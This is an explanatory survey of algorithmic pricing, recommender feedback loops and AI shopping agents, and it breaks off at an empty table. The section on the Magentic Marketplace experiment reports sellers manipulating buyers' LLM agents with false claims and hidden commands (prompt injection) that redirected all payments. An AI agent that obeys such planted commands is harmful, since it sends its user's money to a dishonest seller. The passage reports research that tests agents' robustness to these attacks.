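Field studies suggest that pricing algorithms have raised prices in some markets, including those for petrol in Germany and apartments in the United States. The cause is harder to identify, because software can raise prices in at least three ways. Separate sellers' programs can react to each other, as they do in the laboratory markets. Competitors can also use the same vendor, which may pool their private data and recommend prices that suit the whole group. Or the software may estimate more accurately what customers will pay, which could raise prices even for a seller with no rivals. Better estimates can also lower prices, for example by showing a landlord that demand has fallen.

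### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study pricing software that became widely available to stations in 2017. There was no public list of buyers, so they had to infer from the prices which stations had bought the software.

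A station that suddenly starts changing its price more often may have bought software, but it may also have a new manager. The researchers therefore looked for several changes at about the same time (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, a statistical test picked the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the software's arrival.

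Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. A station might buy it because local competition has become tougher, which would hide some of the software's effect on margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices. To address this, the researchers looked at whether a brand's headquarters helped its stations adopt software, since a station with that help may adopt it for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The headquarters' decisions weren't public either, so the researchers used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

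The effect depended on competition. Margins didn't rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives more detail on markets with two stations. It used three measures of behaviour instead of four and classified about 30% of stations as adopters. If both stations adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and prices by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. If only one adopted, neither margins nor prices changed.

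Better estimates of demand probably don't explain most of the increase, because they should also have helped stations without rivals, whose average prices didn't change significantly. Those stations' highest prices fell, so some of their customers may have benefited.

The timing is consistent with the programs learning to avoid competing. In the draft, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This could discourage price cuts, as punishment did in the laboratory experiments, although a simple price-matching rule would produce a similar pattern.

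The study has two main weaknesses. First, a brand that supports new software may change its pricing policy at the same time, and the method could attribute the policy's effect to the software. Second, the researchers couldn't see which vendor each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, so some local rivals may have shared a program. The study is still good evidence that pricing software weakened competition, but it can't show whether separate programs reacted to each other or a common vendor was responsible. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the brands or software companies.

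### Faster and slower online retailers

Pricing software can also raise prices without learning or punishing rivals. In a 2019 draft, Brown and MacKay examined hourly prices for over-the-counter medicines at five large online retailers and found evidence that the retailers had different pricing technology. The published version, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023), reports that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals.

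A retailer with slower software knows that a faster rival can undercut any price it chooses, so it has little to gain from a low price. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that both retailers therefore charge more than the competitive price, with the faster one charging slightly less than the slower one.

The cost-free two-seller market from the discussion of misjudged demand, where each seller's sales are 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, shows how this works. At the competitive price of 3.33, which both charge if they set prices at the same time, each earns about 22.2. Now suppose that one sets its price in the morning and the other can respond for the rest of the day. For any morning price, the faster seller's most profitable response is:

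faster seller's price = (10 + slower seller's price) ÷ 4

The slower seller can predict this response, so it does best by charging 3.57. The faster seller then charges 3.39. Both sellers earn more than before, about 22.3 for the slower one and 23.0 for the faster one, and every customer pays a higher price.

The increase can be much larger if the faster seller commits to a fixed rule. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer whose software always undercuts a rival by $3. If the faster seller in the two-seller market always undercuts by 0.20, the slower seller can't reduce this gap by cutting its price. The slower seller's most profitable price is then 4.90, close to the monopoly price of 5, and the faster seller charges 4.70. The faster seller could earn more that day by charging less, but the slower seller keeps its price high only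 because it expects the software to follow the rule.

This research concerns separate programs that react to each other and need not share a vendor or pool data. The hourly data show that retailers differ in how they set prices, but the conclusion that these differences raise prices relies on a model of competition. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) reports that a 2022 study of Amazon sellers by Musolff also found that automatic repricing can raise prices.

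### Apartment rents in the United States

Calder-Wang and Kim studied software that recommends rents to landlords, using annual data on rents and occupancy in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Unlike the researchers in Germany, they knew which software many landlords used, because they collected this information from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. By 2019, landlords used pricing software for about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments in the data.

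Two products dominated the market: YieldStar, from the Texas company RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), from the Rainmaker Group. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017 but did not immediately combine the two products.

Calder-Wang and Kim first compared buildings that used the software with buildings of similar quality in the same area that did not. During the recession of 2008–10, the buildings with software lowered their rents and filled more apartments. During the recovery of 2014–16, they charged more and had more vacancies. Coordination alone would not explain the lower rents in the recession, so the software probably helped landlords respond to demand.

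The researchers also found that where more buildings in a neighbourhood used the same product, those buildings had higher rents and lower occupancy. If the software only helped landlords respond to demand, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. Use of the other product in the neighbourhood had no significant effect. This suggests coordination among landlords with the same software, although rising costs in certain neighbourhoods could produce a similar pattern.

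To test for coordination more directly, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose between apartments. Suppose a landlord raises the rent and ten tenants leave, four of them for buildings that use the same software. A landlord who cares only about their own profit counts all ten as lost. Software that maximises its users' combined profit counts only six, because the other four still pay rent to one of those users. It therefore recommends a higher rent. Before RealPage bought LRO, the data were more consistent with users of each product maximising their combined profit than with each landlord maximising their own. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products.

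The test was inconclusive for the combined company, and rents didn't rise significantly more in the markets where the acquisition had most increased concentration. These results could mean that the software wasn't coordinating rents, or that RealPage hadn't yet combined the two systems. RealPage has said that the two products had no access to each other's databases.

### How much did coordination cost renters?

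Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. This figure is the difference between the markups their models predict with and without coordination, not an observed increase. The software was used for about 4.2 million apartments, which would make the annual cost about $1.26 billion, although the paper gives about $1.5 billion.

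The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination, and its estimate was much higher. It put the average cost at $70 a month and the total for 2023 at more than $3.8 billion, according to a summary by the housing organisation NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Neither figure estimates the software's overall effect on rents, because both leave out the effects of pricing that responds better to demand.

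A PYMNTS article offers a reason why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. When most apartments are full, a tenant who faces a rent increase has few other places to go. Landlords then compete less for each other's tenants even without coordination, so they gain less by coordinating.

The results also don't show how the software coordinated rents, if it did. Pooling competitors' private data is one possible mechanism. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which includes its complaint against the company, describes LRO as relying mainly on landlords to enter information about their competitors. YieldStar relied much more on data it collected from landlords' own systems. Yet the group-profit model also fit LRO's users better, so pooled private data may not have been necessary for coordination, unless LRO had worked differently before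 the acquisition.

Pooling data could also raise rents without coordination. A landlord who learns from competitors' leases that demand is strong may raise rents solely to increase their own profit. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are developing a way to separate rents that better information could explain from rents that landlords could sustain only by punishing each other for undercutting.

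### How RealPage's software recommended rents

According to the Department of Justice, RealPage's software collected private data from competing landlords every day, including the rents on signed leases and how many apartments would soon be available. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, used this data to calculate recommended rents, and AI Revenue Management also used it to train its model.

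A lease signed at a recommended rent then became part of the data for competitors' later recommendations. This is a closed loop if landlords follow the recommendations, because one landlord's increase can lead the software to recommend increases to others. According to the complaint, RealPage told a landlord that competitors' data could reveal a chance to raise a rent by $50 instead of $10 that day. None of the rent studies estimates the gain of this loop, and Calder-Wang and Kim's data are annual, so they can't show daily reactions.

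RealPage denies wrongdoing. Calder-Wang and Kim quote its explanation that a building's own supply and demand matter much more than competitors' rents. RealPage says it uses combined, anonymised data to help estimate how renters respond to a change in price, but it hasn't published enough detail to show whether the software estimates their response when one landlord raises the rent or when all its users do. If neighbouring buildings raise their rents too, fewer tenants will leave than if only one building does, so the most profitable rent is higher.

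It is also unclear how often landlords followed the recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a news report that managers accepted them 80–90% of the time. RealPage has said landlords used them less than half the time, according to Fortune's *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide* (2025). The figures may come from different periods or from different ways of counting modified recommendations.

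The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage made it quick to accept a recommendation and slow to decline one, and that it encouraged landlords to turn on automatic acceptance. RealPage's pricing advisers also reviewed property managers' decisions. A low acceptance rate wouldn't prove that the software had little influence, since a manager may start from the recommended rent and change it by only a few dollars.

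### The federal case against RealPage

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain competition. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had agreed to share sensitive data and use RealPage's software to align their rents. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-pricing software. By its own estimate, RealPage had at least 80% of that market. The company has also said that landlords use its software for fewer than 10% of American rental units. Both figures can be true because landlords price most units without such software.

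RealPage and the government filed a proposed settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026). The settlement is a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It is mainly meant to stop competing landlords from exchanging sensitive data through RealPage, but also to discourage them from doing so elsewhere, for example at meetings about rent-pricing software. RealPage must ensure that certain features don't help align competitors' rents, adopt an antitrust compliance policy and cooperate with the government's case.

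A separate settlement would place similar limits on Willow Bridge, one of the largest American apartment managers and a user of the software. The government filed the proposed judgment on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Crowell, it would bar Willow Bridge from using another company's pricing software if that software relied on competitors' private data or combined data from Willow Bridge properties that have different owners. Willow Bridge's own software couldn't use competitors' private data either, whether to train a model or to calculate rents. If the company broke the terms, it would have to accept an outside monitor.

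These restrictions target pooled data. They wouldn't prevent separate programs from reacting to rents that landlords advertise publicly, so they might not stop the kind of effect researchers found at German petrol stations.

### The renters' lawsuits

Renters also sued RealPage and many landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee combined their cases. In December 2023, the court refused to dismiss the claims. According to the law firm Taft's *RealPage Saga Continues*, the judge found it most persuasive that landlords had given RealPage private data knowing it required the same from their competitors and would use everyone's data to recommend rents.

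On 15 October 2026, the court gave final approval to settlements worth $359,925,000 with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025*. About $222 million remains for renters after lawyers' fees and other approved deductions, but before administrative costs. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reports that the landlords also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for its recommendations and to stop using versions of its software that rely on competitors' private data.

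The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the landlords deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The size of the settlement fund therefore doesn't measure how much the software raised rents. Neither do the estimated overcharges of 2–13% ($30–$195 a month on a rent of $1,500), which are used to calculate each renter's share and are not court findings.

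The renters' claims against RealPage and the landlords that did not settle continue, although the headline of Strupp (2026), *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, suggests that the whole case is over. Some states also have their own claims. In May 2026, a judge allowed New Jersey's antitrust case against RealPage and most of the landlords to go ahead. The state argues that all but one of the landlords largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*).

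The renters' settlements limit what states can recover. In July 2026, the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of New Jersey, Kentucky, Maryland, Washington and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders, but not damages on behalf of their residents, Law360's *IN RE* reports.

### When does using the same software count as an agreement?

Federal appeals courts disagree about when competitors that use the same pricing software can be liable. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels. That case began in January 2023 and concerned software from Rainmaker, which had previously sold LRO. In summer 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and neighbouring states, revived similar claims against Atlantic City casino-hotels.

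The courts were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, not whether the hotels had fixed prices. Much of the dispute is about what counts as an agreement. Hotels that independently decide to buy the software may end up with similar prices without any agreement. But if each hotel knowingly supplies private data because its competitors will do the same, a court may infer an agreement even if the hotels never communicate directly. Unless the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, similar lawsuits could have different outcomes in different parts of the country.

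California and New York passed their own laws in 2025. New York's focuses on residential rents, while California's covers shared pricing algorithms more generally. Crowell reports that New Jersey followed in 2026 with the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act. The two acts together regulate rent-setting algorithms and surveillance pricing, in which a seller sets each customer's price using information about that customer.

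Competition law has more difficulty with companies that choose their software separately and share no private data. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries, a company wouldn't break the law just by adopting a pricing algorithm, even if the algorithm led to tacit collusion.

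## Do recommender systems shape the choices they learn from?

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items it shows a user, such as posts in a social media feed or suggestions beside a video. Users mostly see the items near the top of the ranking and click on some of them. The platform adds those clicks to its training data, and the retrained system produces the next ranking. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this retraining loop as potentially endless.

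A recommender learns little about items it places where nobody looks, just as a lender never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The clicks it receives can also be misleading.

### What a click records

A click partly reflects what the user likes and partly where the item appeared. In a simulation of recommender systems, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a simple formula that approximates the effect of position on real click rates:

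pull of position *n* = *n*^(−0.8)

The top position has a pull of 1, the second about 0.57 and the tenth about 0.16.

Suppose users like two videos, A and B, equally, and A happens to be at the top on the first day. If clicks divide in proportion to each position's pull, A gets 1 ÷ (1 + 0.574), or about 64% of them. With 1,000 clicks a day, that is about 635 for A and 365 for B. A system that ranks by total clicks will keep A at the top, and A's lead will grow by about 270 clicks a day. After ten days the totals are about 6,350 and 3,650. The data now seem to show a strong preference for A, although no user has one. If B had started at the top, the totals would be reversed.

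A's share stays at 64% in this example because the top position gives only a limited boost. But a better video can still get stuck in second place. B would get more clicks than A only if users liked it more than 1.74 times as much as A. If they liked it 1.5 times as much, it would get 46% of the clicks and never move up.

The platform can correct for this by dividing each video's clicks by the pull of its position. For the first day, 635 ÷ 1 and 365 ÷ 0.574 are both about 635, so the videos are equal again. The platform needs a good estimate of the pull, which it can get by randomly swapping the order for some users.

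Counting clicks can also overstate a recommender's influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat. She might have searched for a hat anyway. Studies that count all such clicks attribute roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue to recommendations, but the true figure may be much lower. To measure a recommender's influence, researchers need to know what users would have chosen without it.

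### A simulation of growing similarity

Chaney and colleagues simulated what happens when a recommender repeatedly trains on clicks that it has influenced. Each simulated community had 100 users, who chose one item per round and whose tastes never changed. In one version, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for another 50. In the other, it trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

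The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two users each chose ten items and had four in common, their similarity would be 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. With six in common, it would be 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43. Some similarity is desirable because people with the same tastes should get similar recommendations, so the researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes.

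When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more similar than they would have been with the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing, and users didn't like their choices any better. This happened with all four realistic methods, including a simple list of the most popular items and matrix factorisation, which looks for patterns in who clicked on what. Users who benefited less also tended to have become more similar to their nearest match. In a preliminary test, weighting clicks to correct for the recommender's influence made users less similar and more satisfied.

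The simulation's result is an early hypothesis about real platforms, not evidence of what happens on them. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes the same comparison between training once and training repeatedly, so other researchers can vary the assumptions. Pedreschi and colleagues also describe a theoretical study by Jiang and others in which a perfectly accurate recommender quickly narrowed users' interests. A larger pool of items and some randomness in users' choices slowed the narrowing.

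According to Pedreschi and colleagues, a field study by Fleder and others found that users of a music service who received recommendations bought more and were more alike in the variety of what they bought. The study was observational, so the recommendations may not have caused the similarity. Most field researchers have instead studied whether recommenders push people towards partisan content or more extreme opinions. Chaney and colleagues suggest that both problems could arise when a system relies too heavily on what it has learned about its users.

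### Separating the viewer from the algorithm on YouTube

Viewing records don't show what people would have watched without YouTube's recommendations, and bots that follow every recommendation don't show what a person would have chosen. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined the two approaches.

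The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel of American desktop users, 93 from people who watched far-right channels and 32 from people who watched centrist ones. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos from it, so that the recommender had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top one in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.

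On average, the bots that let YouTube choose watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The baseline gap was between 0.016 and 0.047 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. It grew by about 0.002 or 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so 30 such videos would add roughly one standard deviation to the gap. The recommender made little difference for centrist viewers.

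When a bot always follows recommendations, each recommendation determines the next video it watches, which then affects later recommendations. This is a closed loop with no human judgement in it. If the loop gain for partisanship were above 1, these bots should have drifted towards increasingly partisan videos, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such trend over the 60 videos.

In a second experiment, bots copied 44 heavy viewers of far-right content for 30 videos and then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage changed more slowly, while the sidebar changed about as fast as before.

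The results may not apply to YouTube before 2019, when it changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The bots also squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. More fundamentally, a person's history can reflect past recommendations as well as their own preferences. Someone may have discovered a far-right channel through a recommendation years earlier, but the experiment treats their continued viewing as their own choice. The experiment therefore measures how the recommender affects the next 60 videos, not how the person came to like those channels.

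### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Even if recommendations change what people watch, they may not change what people think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 8,883 American participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the simulation.

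Two common theories about recommender systems are the filter bubble, in which a system recommends more of what a person already watches, and the rabbit hole, in which its recommendations also become increasingly extreme.

Three of the experiments tested filter bubbles on a site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched up to five videos, for an average of 23 minutes in total. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. Two of the four took the same political side as the last video in the balanced version, and three of the four did in the slanted version.

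The slanted version has a weak effect on someone who chooses at random. If the first video is liberal, the next has a 75% chance of being liberal, and the chances for the three after that are 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The excess over 50% halves each time, so the loop gain is 0.5. Over the four choices, this person's share of liberal videos would be only about 12 percentage points higher than with balanced recommendations. For the imbalance to last, the viewer would also have to prefer one side.

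Slanted recommendations lowered the share of liberal videos that conservative participants chose by 12 percentage points, and raised it by 6 points for liberal participants. But their opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), almost all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The two exceptions were in the same minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

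The fourth experiment tested the effect of rabbit holes by assigning 1,032 participants to fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that didn't. Liu and colleagues also found that real YouTube recommendations on these topics didn't become more extreme, and that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

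These results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on the two issues. They can't rule out an effect from months or years of viewing, or on a small group of especially susceptible people. The recommendations also didn't depend on what a participant had watched before the experiment, so the site was less personalised than YouTube.

### Changing the feeds people already use

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that altered the feeds of X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where an LLM identified posts that expressed hostility between parties or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. The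 study lasted ten days, with feeds altered for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards supporters of the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a control group with normal feeds. Those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group. The 95% confidence intervals run from almost zero to 4 or 5 degrees, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert also cautions that the study took place at a heated point in the campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

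A recommender system trained on engagement would learn to show more hostile posts if people engage more with them. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. In this early version of the paper, changing the feeds had no significant effect on engagement, but The Decoder reports that participants with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If that is right, a platform that ranks posts by engagement has a commercial reason to keep hostile ones near the top.

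A larger and longer experiment suggests that platforms don't have to make this trade-off. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a six-month trial on three platforms during the 2024 campaign. The 9,386 desktop users either kept their normal feeds or received one of five alternative rankings. The alternative rankings reduced polarisation without reducing engagement.

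Both experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X itself used in the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Beforehand, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The table shows the difference in percentage points between people who switched and those who stayed on their original feed.

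| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Giving priority to Republican issues | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finding the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on all five outcomes, while switching it off had no significant effect on any. On a combined measure of political attitudes, people who switched it on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

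Switching the algorithm off may have had so little effect because it had already changed which accounts some users followed. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. The University of St.Gallen reports that users kept following these accounts after they switched the algorithm off. A chronological feed draws on the accounts a user follows, so it still reflects some of the algorithm's past influence.

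This could also explain an earlier result on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Engagement fell, but political attitudes didn't change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't rule out an earlier effect of the algorithm, because its influence may last after the feed is replaced.

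The comparison between switching the algorithm on and off has a weakness, though. X uses the algorithmic feed by default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably chosen it. They may have responded more strongly to the algorithm because they differed from other users, not just because it was new to them.

### What short experiments can miss

In all of these experiments, researchers changed what a limited number of people saw, while creators went on posting for everyone else. A change across the whole platform could have a different effect because creators would respond to it.

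Suppose a platform has 100 million users who are equally likely to see a creator's hostile posts. An experiment that hides 90% of these posts from 1,000 users reduces the creator's audience by 0.0009%, which is too little for the creator to notice. If the platform did the same for all its users, the creator would lose 90% of the audience and might write calmer posts, move to another platform or look for hostile wording that the software doesn't recognise. Hiding the posts from everyone could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than the experiment suggests.

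Pedreschi and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which navigation apps increased travel times and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a certain level. A trial with a few drivers on real roads could miss this problem.

These possibilities do not show that recommenders have large effects through creators. If a small experiment finds no effect, there may or may not be one across the platform. A platform could investigate by introducing a new ranking in some language communities before others and comparing what creators post in each. This would work best where creators and their audiences mostly share a language, so that few people see both rankings.

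To study the whole loop, researchers would also need data from many rounds. Pedreschi and colleagues say those data should include the recommendations each user received, how the user responded and how the platform retrained its system on the responses. Outside researchers typically see only the users' choices and don't know how often a platform retrains.

### Creators and AI-made content

Creators can also form a loop with a recommender. They post something, see how widely the platform spreads it and make more of what does well. Chaney and colleagues note that Amazon and Netflix already use data on their customers' behaviour to decide what to produce. A recommender may therefore influence which films get made as well as which ones people see first.

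Generative AI could speed up this loop by making posts quicker to make. Suppose one post in 100 happens to suit the ranking well enough to spread widely. Someone who makes one post a day will wait 100 days on average for a success. A program that makes 100 posts a day will average one success a day, and can use it as a model for the next day's posts. The program could adapt to the ranking this way even if its owner didn't know how the ranking worked.

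This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments on YouTube and X didn't test it. They didn't separate AI-made posts from human ones, so they don't show how common AI-made material is in people's feeds or whether its producers adapt to the ranking.

They also don't show whether ranking systems favour AI-written content. LLMs that screen job applications often favour LLM-written text, but many recommenders work differently. Matrix factorisation, for example, uses records of who clicked on what and doesn't analyse the text. AI-written posts would do better in such a system only if they attracted more clicks. A direct bias towards AI-written text is more likely if a platform uses an LLM to judge the quality of posts. The platform could check for this by comparing the LLM's scores for pairs of posts with the same content, one written by a person and one by an AI, before any user has seen the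 posts.

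## What happens when AI agents bargain with each other?

When a shopper's AI agent negotiates with a seller's, each offer affects the other side's next one, so even a single negotiation is a short interaction loop. It normally ends quickly because the two prices move closer together. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for an old folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. A longer loop could form over many purchases if sellers learned what shopping agents tend to choose and changed their offers to match.

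### From instructions to payment

An automated purchase starts with the user's instructions, such as a request for wireless headphones under $150. The agent searches for sellers, asks them questions, compares or negotiates their offers, then accepts one and pays. The user could step in at any stage, for example by choosing which sellers the agent contacts, but several services launched in 2026 don't ask for approval until just before payment.

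OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and card, then authorises the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real one. The wallet is initially available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US. OpenAI expects users will later be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category or time.

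OpenAI's previous attempt, Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025 and let American users buy single items from Etsy sellers inside a chat (OpenAI, *Buy it in ChatGPT*, 2025). The company discontinued it in March 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that few merchants adopted it, partly because OpenAI charged a 4% fee on each sale.

Other companies give agents different amounts of freedom. Shopify lets an agent place an order once the buyer has authorised it, according to The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP*. The Indian payments company Cashfree planned to start processing agents' purchases on 6 November. Its co-founder said in CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live* (2026) that agents could read an order but not change it.

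Walmart has announced a system in which customers approve every purchase by default but can let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200 (MediaNews, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA i Kanadzie*, 2026). PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, already offers spending limits and optional notice before each purchase. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent from its site.

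All this was still a tiny share of online shopping in July, according to Fortune (2026). Many shoppers are also wary. In a survey by the identity-software company Okta, cited in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), only 31% said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first. These services mainly help an agent buy at the merchant's set price. The evidence on agents that bargain with each other comes from experiments.

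### The advantage of answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. LLM agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked the restaurants' agents about prices and amenities, received offers and paid for one.

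The researchers measured how well each customer did with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. The fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22. A customer who wants live music and pays $10 for the dish gains $12 if the restaurant has music and loses $10 if it doesn't.

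When the search gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total benefit for all customers. With a more realistic search, the leading commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes but ignored amenities. This is a real benefit to customers, who would otherwise have had to phone several restaurants to learn what the agents found out.

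In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in this test, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time depending on the model and market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but it was smaller in some cases. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5.

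How much this costs a customer depends on the offers. Suppose three equally suitable restaurants charge $9, $10 and $11 and reply in random order. An agent that waits for all three pays $9, while one that takes the first offer pays $10 on average. If the most expensive restaurant buys faster software and always replies first, the agent that takes the first offer pays $11 every time. Restaurants would then have more reason to compete on speed than on price. The experiment didn't test whether businesses would respond this way, because neither side learned from earlier sales.

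Some businesses in the experiment tried to manipulate the customers' agents. They invented awards, made false claims about rivals or hid commands to the agent in their descriptions (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. A customer's choice of agent could therefore affect how well they are protected against fraud, as well as the price they pay.

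### What a weaker negotiator costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Each LLM played both roles against every other LLM and against itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

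To estimate the cost of having a weaker agent, the researchers compared negotiations over the 39 cases in which every pairing in the table reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger agent.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Change in average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
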